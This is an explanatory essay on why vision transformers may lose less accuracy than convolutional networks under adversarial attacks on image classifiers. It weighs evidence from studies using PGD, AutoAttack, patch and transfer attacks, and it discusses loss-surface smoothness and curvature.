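# Why vision transformers may resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks: smoother loss surfaces and weaker inductive bias

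## What is being compared, and what are the two explanations?

Vision transformers and convolutional networks both take an image, as a grid of numbers, and return a probability for every label on a fixed list. Most image recognition used convolutional networks until 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. Within a year, several research groups had noticed that vision transformers seemed to lose less accuracy than convolutional networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause a mistake. Nobody had designed the transformers to have this advantage. Two explanations soon followed, one about how smoothly a transformer's error grows as the image changes and the other about which visual patterns a transformer learns.

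Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Convolutional networks

The simplest kind of neural network layer connects every input number to every output number and gives each connection its own weight. According to the textbook section *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, such a layer needs a billion weights to produce only 1,000 outputs from a one-megapixel grey photograph. It also makes no use of how the pixels are arranged. The same textbook's chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that if you apply one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image and retrain a network of fully connected layers, it reaches the same accuracy as before, although the pictures now look like static to a person.

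A convolutional layer uses a small grid of weights called a kernel, often three by three. The layer places the kernel over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and writes the sum of the products to the matching place in an output grid. It then moves the kernel by a distance called the stride and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A colour image has three channels, so the kernel has a slice for each (27 weights in all for a three-by-three kernel), and the layer sums across the slices. Each additional kernel produces another output grid, or feature map, as Dumoulin and Visin describe in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016). The network applies a simple nonlinear function to these maps and passes the results to the next layer.

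Convolution builds assumptions about images into a network before training. Such assumptions are a form of inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes as whatever lets a learning algorithm favour one solution over another independently of the data. Convolution introduces locality, since each output depends only on pixels close together, and weight sharing, since the same weights are applied across the whole image. Both suit photographs, because neighbouring pixels vary together far more than distant ones do and the statistics of a photograph are much the same in one corner as in another. Stacking layers adds a hierarchy in which units in later layers draw on wider windows of the original image, each still centred on the unit's own position.

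Weight sharing makes convolution shift equivariant, meaning that shifting the image and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting. This holds for a convolution with stride one, but only roughly for a whole network. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that the steps that shrink the feature maps break this property. For example, keeping the larger number of each successive pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Real networks contain several such steps, and Zhang found that small shifts of a photograph could greatly change the predicted probability of the right class.

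The most important convolutional networks in the comparison are ResNet, whose layers add their output to their input; BiT (Big Transfer), a family of enlarged ResNets; and ConvNeXt, a later network that uses several design choices from transformers.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. An image of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, gives 14 patches of 16 by 16 pixels along each side, or 196 in all. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map, shared by all patches, turns into a vector called a token. The model then adds a position code to each token, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also puts one extra token at the front, for a total of 197, and uses that token's final state as the summary of the image. In the name ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the "Base" size, with 12 layers and 86 million weights,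 and "16" is the patch width in pixels.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, itself included, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The new content of the token is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

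Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division keeps the scores from growing with d. Large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called "heads", and joins the results. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats these steps.

The self-attention formula does not refer to position. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) describes self-attention as permutation equivariant and as assuming a graph in which every element connects to every other. Permutation equivariance means that reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way without otherwise changing them. Because every element is connected, a patch in the top left corner can influence one in the bottom right within a single layer,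 whereas a stack of small convolutional kernels needs many layers.

In this sense, a ViT has a weaker inductive bias, but it still has some. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) describes which biases remain. A ViT has no spatial hierarchy. It keeps weight sharing, because it applies the same patch map and per-token network at every location. It also keeps some locality, because it always processes the 256 pixels of a patch together, while information from outside the patch reaches them only through attention. Position codes add more locality if the designer fixes them by formula, because smooth formulas give neighbouring patches similar codes, whereas learned codes start without this information. Nguyen and colleagues also removed the patches and made every pixel a token. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 83.7%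 with two-by-two patches to 86.4% for a model of the same size, so an image classifier does not need built-in locality.

A convolutional network's stronger inductive bias does reduce the data it needs, however. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs fell a few points short of comparable ResNets after training on ImageNet alone, and overtook them only after pre-training on much larger datasets. In one matched pair, the ViT was much worse than a ResNet-50 after pre-training on 9 million images and better from 90 million upwards. They also found that nearby patches had similar learned position codes in the trained ViTs, and that in the lowest layers some attention heads spread over most of the image while others stayed within a small neighbourhood. A ViT can therefore learn from data some of the locality that is built into a convolutional network, which complicates any argument that infers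 what a trained model has learned from its architecture alone.

Hybrid models fall between the pure designs, adding local processing to a transformer. Some give the transformer feature maps from a ResNet instead of raw patches. T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens step by step before the main layers, and Swin limits attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

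Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attack turns this around. It holds the weights fixed and changes the image so as to increase the loss. For a clean image x₀ with label y, the attacker's problem, as Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, write it, is to

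maximise L(x, y) over x, subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint allows every pixel value to change at once, each by at most ε, the attack radius. The attack succeeds if the model's answer is no longer y.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the radius, and repeats:

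xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Shao and colleagues ran 40 such steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes only one. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack at a particular radius. It can overstate the model's robustness, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. This can happen when the model's gradients are a poor guide for the search, a problem called gradient masking.

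AutoAttack is designed to reduce that risk. It combines two refined versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a class boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries out changes and checks the model's output. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The choice of attack can greatly affect measured robustness. At a radius of 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 40.0% for a Swin model under PGD and 7.9% under AutoAttack.

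Papers state radii on different scales. A standard image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255, so a radius of 0.001 of the pixel range is about a quarter of a grey level, and 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01 are roughly 0.8, 1.3 and 2.6 levels. The usual ImageNet benchmark radius is 4/255, or four grey levels, nearly sixteen times the smallest of these. Changes of all these sizes are hard or impossible to see. Only an attacker who can pass decimal values straight to the network can use the smallest radius, because saving the image would round the changes away. The early evidence for a transformer advantage comes mostly from this low end. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16 had 48.1% accuracy and a ResNet-18 had 14.3%, while at 0.01 both had zero.

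### Adversarial and natural robustness

"Robustness" also has a second meaning in this literature, and writers often switch between the two without saying so. Natural robustness is accuracy under changes that arise without reference to any model and are usually easy to see, such as noise, blur, fog, or sketches given to a model trained on photographs. It is closer to an average over many large changes. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change that a search can find against one particular model within a tiny radius. A good score on natural robustness therefore implies little about adversarial robustness.

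*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) illustrates how general robustness can be mistaken for adversarial robustness. It compares ViT with BiT on six variants of ImageNet, which include corruptions, unusual renderings and changed backgrounds, and ViT did better on most counts. None of the six involves an attack. One of them, ImageNet-A, is labelled "natural adversarial examples", but it consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, not images produced by the constrained maximisation above. ViT's accuracy there was 28.1%, more than four times that of a comparable BiT, but this result has no direct bearing on PGD. Paul and Chen ran six further experiments to explain ViT's robustness, and only two of them used adversarial perturbations.

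### The two explanations

The smoothness explanation comes from one of those two experiments. Paul and Chen took 100 ImageNet images that both models classified correctly and attacked each model using PGD with a radius of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is again 0.001 of the pixel range. During the attack, the loss of ViT-L/16 rose much more slowly than that of BiT, and they concluded that ViT has a smoother loss landscape with respect to changes in the input. This result alone nearly restates what it is meant to explain, since a model whose loss barely rises under attack is more or less by definition a model that resists the attack. Smoothness can explain robustness only if it can be measured separately, such as by how steep the loss is around a clean image or how quickly that steepness changes from point to point. The explanation then makes testable predictions. ViTs should be smoother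 than convolutional networks of equal accuracy, smoother models should be more robust both within and between families, and a training method that smooths a convolutional network should close much of the gap. If the architecture is the cause, the difference should also remain when both kinds of model are trained in the same way. Paul and Chen's models were trained differently. ViT's training used dropout, which randomly switches off units, and the Adam optimiser, while BiT's used no dropout and a different optimiser.

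Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learn. They argue that ViTs learn fewer high-frequency patterns, meaning fine edges, lines and textures that correlate with a label in the training data but carry little of its meaning. Small convolutional kernels are well suited to detecting such patterns, and a tiny perturbation can erase or imitate them, so a model that relies on them is easy to fool. If they are right, an attack restricted to high frequencies should do far more damage to convolutional networks than to ViTs, and one restricted to low frequencies should not show the same difference. Putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer should also raise its accuracy on clean images and lower its robustness. The weak point is that Shao and colleagues call these patterns "spurious". A spurious feature is one that is no part of what the label means, and it can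 be coarse, like the water behind a boat, while fine detail such as a zebra's stripes can be good evidence. The explanation therefore needs separate evidence that ViTs use less fine detail and that they use fewer spurious features.

Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations did not start out as rivals. Both could be true, because a model that ignores fine texture will also have a loss that changes little when the texture changes. In that case, the model's features would cause the smoothness. The feature explanation depends on a ViT's advantage lying mainly in the high frequencies, a pattern that smoothness alone gives no reason to expect.

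## Are vision transformers really harder to attack?

The claim that transformers resist attack rests largely on comparisons of trained models, and Shao and colleagues ran one of the broadest. They downloaded publicly available weights for models that other groups had trained without adversarial training. They measured each model's accuracy on clean ImageNet test images, then ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The table shows the percentage of images that some of the models classified correctly.

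| Model | Type | Clean | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | ViT | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| DeiT-S/16 | ViT | 77.7 | 30.2 | 1.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | ViT | 81.3 | 20.4 | 0.3 |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled | ViT | 81.8 | 42.7 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | Hybrid | 84.0 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
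| T2T-ViT-14 | Hybrid | 80.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 |
| Swin-S | Hybrid | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| SEResNet50 | Convolutional | 75.7 | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolutional | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 |

ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d are easy to compare because their clean accuracy is identical. Under attack at a radius of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy is 35 percentage points higher. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about three points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap. However, this ViT-S/16 is also larger, with 49 million weights, about twice as many as the ResNet.

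The lead exists only at very small radii. At 0.003, still less than one grey level, ViT-S/16 falls to 6.0%, which is lower than the ResNet's score at 0.001. An attacker can therefore cancel the transformer's advantage by tripling the radius. At 0.01 every model in the table scores 0.1% or less, so none would withstand a determined attacker. The transformers are harder to attack only in the sense that the smallest successful perturbation tends to be somewhat larger.

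### One design, many scores

Four of the models in the table share the ViT-B/16 design, apart from one extra token in the distilled version, but their robust accuracy at 0.001 ranges from 20.4% to 59.8%. That spread is wider than the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet. The four models differ in how they were trained. DeiT (data-efficient image transformer) is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The original ViT-B/16 first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. The distilled DeiT also learned to reproduce the answers of a convolutional network, which surprisingly doubled its robust accuracy. The model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, scored highest. DeiT-B scored lowest, level with SEResNet50, a ResNet with an added mechanism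 for reweighting its feature maps.

The figures in Shao and colleagues' introduction, 59.8% for ViTs and at most 16.7% for convolutional networks, therefore need careful reading. Shao and colleagues compare the SAM-trained transformer with VGG16, a design from 2014, and leave out SEResNet50. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) later attributes the figures to adversarial training, which neither model had.

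Architecture may still matter, but the table does not show that self-attention makes models more robust. Swin-S uses self-attention and scores below ResNet50-32x4d. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention, and its 34.5% is higher than any convolutional network's score in the comparison. If anything in the design helps, it could as plausibly be working on patches with little built-in locality as attention. But the models also differ in training, so neither result is conclusive.

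In one of two further tests, Shao and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which produces a guarantee instead of an attack. A model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. The size of the majority gives a distance within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change that answer. This distance is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, not the largest change to a single pixel value. With a denoising network in front of each classifier, the guarantee at a distance of 0.1 covered 59.4% of images for ViT-S/16, 51.6% for ConvNeXt-S and 45.8% for ResNet50.

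A weak attack cannot inflate these guarantees, but ViT-S/16's advantage may mostly reflect a better tolerance of random noise, which is part of natural robustness. It correctly classified 64.8% of images that had been noised and then denoised, compared with about 48% for the ResNets. That difference is at least as large as the difference in the guarantees.

In their other test, Shao and colleagues used an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, and four convolutional networks kept between 10.8% and 11.8%. They read this as agreeing with their main result, but the difference is too small to count as a gap.

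### Does pre-training explain it?

Pre-training could explain the difference, since the original ViTs had seen far more images than most of the convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues thought it made no difference, because two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images scored only 6.5% and 8.1% at a radius of 0.001. But those networks had learned by unusual, partly supervised methods, so they differed from the others in more than the amount of data.

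Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, varied the amount of pre-training data more cleanly. They compared ViTs and BiT ResNets of several sizes, pre-trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million images. They then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet. They attacked the models on 1,000 images with either the fast gradient sign method or eight-step PGD, changing pixel values by at most one grey level.

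More pre-training data made the models more robust in this experiment. Larger models also tended to be more robust than smaller ones, although under PGD the benefit of size diminished beyond about 300 million weights. The transformers' advantage did not depend on extra data, since among models trained on ImageNet alone, ViTs withstood the attacks better than ResNets of equal size. The difference was larger under PGD than under the one-step method.

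Which model did better also depended on the attack. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets outperformed the ViTs against the one-step attack but not against PGD, where the ViTs did better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that this is because the ViT's first layer maps a whole patch at once, so a single gradient step can produce a pattern coordinated across many pixels, while an attack on a ResNet needs several steps to build one. A comparison using only the one-step attack would have favoured the ResNets for a reason that has little to do with how close the nearest adversarial example is.

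Eight-step PGD is a fairly weak attack. Each step was an eighth of a grey level, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if all eight steps pushed it in the same direction. Models can also score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, as Swin-S did, and the difference varies between designs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of data than about the exact size of the gap.

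The ViTs trained only on ImageNet had the advantage under PGD but did worse than comparable ResNets on images with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested 2,511 combinations of small shifts and rotations on each image, counting an attack as successful if any of them caused a mistake. ViTs with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of comparable size, and those with 32-pixel patches did worse. Together with the bending attack, this suggests that the transformers' advantage does not extend from changes in pixel values to changes in geometry.

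### Matching the training

The most direct challenge came in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021). They objected that earlier studies had ignored differences in training and compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers, for example a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and a ViT-B with 86 million. They trained a DeiT-S with 22 million weights and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two networks reached almost equal clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

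Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, the DeiT-S scored 22.1% and the ResNet-50 scored 17.8% on all 50,000 validation images. At the usual benchmark radius of 4/255, both scored zero. At the smaller radius, these two models of similar size and accuracy were 4.3 points apart, compared with 35 points for two public checkpoints. Part of the difference is that the public DeiT-S scored higher, at 30.2% in Shao and colleagues' test. Its standard training is three times as long and includes more augmentation.

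Even in this comparison, Bai and colleagues trained the DeiT-S with the AdamW optimiser and three kinds of strong augmentation, but the ResNet-50 with plain stochastic gradient descent and none of the three. The remaining 4.3 points could therefore come from the architecture, the optimiser, the augmentation or some combination. The large number of test images rules out sampling error, but the gap could also reflect variation between training runs of the same network.

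Their best-known result comes instead from training both networks on adversarial examples. At a radius of 4/255, the DeiT-S reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. They then changed the ResNet's activation function, the nonlinear function that follows each layer. ResNets use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps at zero. Transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape without the sharp corner. With GELU, the ResNet-50 reached 35.51%. Changing a component unrelated to attention or convolution had closed a nine-point gap that seemed to come from attention.

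The experiment does not show that GELU also accounts for the gap in ordinary training, because a smooth activation function may help mainly by giving adversarial training better gradients to learn from. ConvNeXt is evidence against that explanation, since it also uses GELU but had only 15.9% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.001 in Shao and colleagues' test. In Bai and colleagues' data, the answer to their title question therefore depends on the training method. The transformer had no advantage after adversarial training with the same activation function, but it kept a small one after ordinary training.

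### The same method on both architectures

Self-supervised learning also lets researchers compare architectures while keeping training more consistent. A network learns from unlabeled images, typically by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, and researchers then train a simple classifier on its features. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked ResNets and ViTs that other groups had trained with two such methods, DINO and MoCo v3. In DINO, the network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. MoCo v3 also pushes the outputs for different photographs apart.

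Which architecture was more robust depended on the training method. Under 20-step PGD, the ViT kept 51.0% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 25.7% when both were trained with DINO. With MoCo v3, the ViT kept 33.4% and the ResNet-50 kept 42.4%. Clean accuracy was between 73% and 77% for all four models, too narrow a range to explain the reversal. Using 40 steps instead of 20 did not change the pattern. The attack radius is given as 0.25 without a unit, but accuracies this high make sense only if it means a quarter of a grey level, which is almost exactly the radius at which Shao and colleagues found their largest gaps.

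Longer training alone doesn't explain why the MoCo ResNet beat the ViT of similar size. The ResNet made 1,000 passes through the data, but a version stopped after 100 still scored 37.9%, more than the ViT. A MoCo ViT with roughly four times as many weights beat the ResNet by less than three points.

These are PGD scores on public checkpoints, and a method's settings usually differ between architectures, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of architecture. AutoAttack might also change the margins. Still, the MoCo result counts against the claim that the ViT design always produces greater robustness. It seems more likely that architecture and training method interact, so that a ViT can be more or less robust than a convolutional network depending on what it was trained to do.

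### What would a fair comparison be?

Shao and colleagues knew of the objection about training but followed Paul and Chen in using models that their designers had tuned individually, arguing that a common recipe might suit one architecture better than another. Bai and colleagues' own experiments lend this some support. When they applied the ResNet's recipe to the adversarial training of a DeiT-S, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points, to 31.9%, and its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. When they used AdamW for the ResNet-50, adversarial training collapsed.

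But the alternative has a weakness that Shao and colleagues do not address. Designers tune their recipes for clean accuracy, so "each at its best" describes the models' accuracy, not their robustness at a quarter of a grey level. The range of scores for ViT-B/16 suggests how much robustness can vary when nobody is trying to improve it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the question of which available model is harder to fool from the question of whether the architecture is the cause. Testing the available models as they are is enough for the first question, but the second requires comparing models that differ only in architecture. Supporters of the smoothness and feature explanations assume that the architecture is the cause when they present these explanations as consequences of the transformer design.

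Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, showed that convolutional networks and transformers can be closely matched. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with exactly the settings used for DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. The ResNet-50 reached 78.8% clean accuracy against 79.9% for DeiT-small, so the transformer's settings did it no obvious harm. They also found that two normalisation techniques, which BiT uses and the standard ViT does not, strongly affected how easily an attack could fool a ResNet-18. They therefore warn against attributing differences between ViT and BiT, the models Paul and Chen compared, to architecture. However, Gu and colleagues built their matched pairs to study a different kind of attack, one that changes only a small part of the image.

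### Attacks on a single patch

Gu and colleagues replaced one 16-by-16 square, about 0.5% of the image and exactly aligned with one of the transformer's input patches, with pixel values chosen to do the most damage. They took the images that both models had classified correctly and measured the fooling rate, the share misclassified after the attack. One patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and the matched ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. DeiT-small did better than the ResNet-50 when ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur replaced the adversarial pattern. With 96 of the 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and the ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

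Self-attention may explain both results. A patch with little useful content can receive a small attention weight and do little harm. But an attacker can design a patch whose key matches many queries. That patch then receives a large weight across the image in a single layer, whereas a small convolutional kernel would spread its effect only to nearby positions.

Several of Gu and colleagues' tests support this account. Dividing the attention scores by a constant larger than one before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly, made the transformers more robust to patches and barely reduced their clean accuracy. Placing the square at random, so that it usually covered only parts of several input patches, reduced the fooling rate for DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%. MLP-Mixer, which has patches but no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to the ResNet-50's. Swin, which computes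 attention only within small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Swin did well against patches but very badly against Shao and colleagues' small changes to the whole image, which is a good reason not to treat robustness as a single quantity.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for this weakness. It finds the patch that receives the most attention from the others, then optimises that patch's pixels to cause a mistake and attract more attention. For ResNets, which have no attention weights, they chose the patch with the largest gradients. They tested official checkpoints on 2,500 images. When they attacked one patch, with no limit on how much its pixels could change, accuracy fell to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Yet under PGD at a radius of 0.001, the same DeiT-S was 18.7 points more accurate than the same ResNet-50.

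Fu and colleagues then limited how far each pixel value in the patch could move, which shows where the order changes:

| Largest change, in grey levels | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| 16 | 60.62 | 43.71 |
| 32 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| 128 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 |

The number of altered pixels had a similar effect. When the attack could change only 0.05% of the image's pixels, all within one patch, DeiT-S had 68.99% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 57.01%. At 0.5%, DeiT-S fell to 7.89% and ResNet-50 to 24.00%. The transformer did better against faint or sparse changes and worse against strong, dense ones.

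The two studies disagree on faint patches. Gu and colleagues also tried a limit of eight grey levels and found the transformer slightly easier to fool than the ResNet, at 4.1% against 2.9%. Doubling the patch's width widened the gap to 38.7% against 20.9%. The studies may disagree partly because their attacks choose the patch differently. Training probably also contributes, since Gu and colleagues' ResNet was trained with DeiT's augmentation and the official ResNet in Fu and colleagues' test was not.

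Bai and colleagues provide evidence that training data matters a great deal to robustness. They used an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Their DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while their ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. They then retrained the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. Adding random distortions of the training images raised it to 52.4%, above the transformer. Frequent training on images with pasted rectangles makes a network more robust to pasted patches, whatever its architecture. In this case, the transformer's apparent advantage came from its training data.

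Patch attacks show that global attention does not protect a model in general. They do not refute the finding about small changes to the whole image, because they constrain the attacker differently. When the training recipes are matched and the patch is unrestricted, attention is the more likely source of the weakness.

### Examples that fool one family and spare the other

An attacker without access to a model's weights can make adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. This works poorly between ViTs and ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested it on four ViT-ResNet pairs pre-trained on JFT-300M, using PGD with perturbations limited to one grey level. Examples made on the ViTs lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while those made on the ResNets lowered the ViTs' accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

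Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with the one-step attack, at radii of up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Examples from convolutional networks rarely fooled ViTs, while those from ViTs were more effective against other models. Within a family, examples transferred well. According to Mondal and Jagtap, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) found that strong attacks with full access reduced ViTs to almost zero accuracy, as they did convolutional networks, but that examples made for one family did not easily fool the other. A combination of a ViT and a BiT was therefore much harder to fool without access to the weights, because one perturbation would have to work on both.

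Weak transfer between the two families suggests that they are sensitive to different patterns, as we would expect from the feature explanation. This is only modest evidence, because a difference in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that one family is safer, and some attacks hardly transfer even within a family. Gu and colleagues found that a small adversarial patch made for one model fooled another in at most 2.2% of cases, even when both were ResNets or both were DeiTs.

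Transfer attacks also provide a rough check for gradient masking, because they do not depend on the target's own gradients. If ViTs only had misleading gradients, examples made on a ResNet might fool them more often than a direct attack does, but they do not. However, examples that transfer so poorly would probably also fail to reveal a masked weakness, so AutoAttack's gradient-free component is the better check.

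### The gap that survives

The robustness advantage of vision transformers is narrower than early reports suggested. After ordinary training, plain ViTs usually keep more accuracy than ResNets when an attack changes pixel values across the whole image by less than about one grey level. Bai and colleagues compared models matched for size, training length and clean accuracy, though not for optimiser or augmentation, and found a lead of 4.3 points under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001. Public checkpoints can differ by 35 points, but changes in training alone shift the result for a single transformer design by 39. The lead disappears at a radius of 0.01. It does not extend to Swin or to small ViTs trained with MoCo v3, and it reverses against strong adversarial patches. The smoothness and feature accounts therefore cannot treat robustness as a fixed consequence of the transformer design. They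 have to explain a modest tendency at very small radii and why training can enlarge, remove or reverse it.

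## Does the loss rise more slowly when a transformer's input is attacked?

The smoothness explanation needs a definition of "smooth" that does not already include robustness. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) lists several meanings used in deep learning, including differentiability, Lipschitz continuity and robustness to input perturbations. Differentiability, roughly the absence of sharp corners, does not distinguish robust models from vulnerable ones, since ConvNeXt uses the same GELU activation as ViT but is much easier to attack. Lipschitz continuity limits how steep a function can be anywhere in a region, but a loose limit is little help in judging how steep the loss is near a particular image.

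An attack starts from one image and stays very close to it, so the useful definition of smoothness is local. It covers both the slope, which is how steeply the loss rises at the clean image, and the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes nearby.

### Slope and curvature

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x, which lists how strongly the loss responds to each pixel value. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. For a small change δ,

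L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

An attacker with radius ε maximizes the slope term by moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes this step. The slope term then equals ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The curvature term depends on the Euclidean length of the change, which is at most ε√d for an image with d pixel values. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, meaning the greatest curvature in any direction, and λ is positive, then to second order

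L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ λdε²

Tripling the radius triples the slope term and multiplies the curvature term by nine, so the slope term dominates if the radius is small enough. The transformers' advantage exists mostly below one grey level, which makes slope the more obvious place to look for its cause. Whether a quarter of a grey level is small enough for the slope term to dominate depends on how curved the model's loss is.

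This bound relies on the quadratic approximation. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure that does not. Their local linearity error is the largest gap, anywhere within the radius, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction made from the clean image:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ|

It follows directly that

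L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + γ(ε, x)

This holds exactly for any differentiable loss. But γ is hard to compute, because finding the largest gap is as hard as finding the best attack. Qin and colleagues searched for this gap with 50 gradient steps. Such a search can miss the worst point, so the measured γ can be too low for the same reason that measured robust accuracy can be too high.

### How curvature came into the argument

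Researchers connected curvature with robustness before vision transformers existed. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and briefly fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of four grey levels rose from 0.2% to 56.9%, and the curvature of its loss around test images fell sharply.

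They then worked out how curvature should affect robustness in a problem with two classes, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the model changes its answer, and let r be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that achieves this. Then

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖ / λ) · (√(1 + 2λc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

An upper bound of the same form uses only the part of the gradient along the direction of greatest curvature. For example, if the slope ‖g‖ and the required rise c are both 1, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 when there is almost no curvature. The bound falls to one half at a curvature of 4 and to one third at a curvature of 12. More curvature therefore brings adversarial examples closer, provided that the slope and the required rise stay the same.

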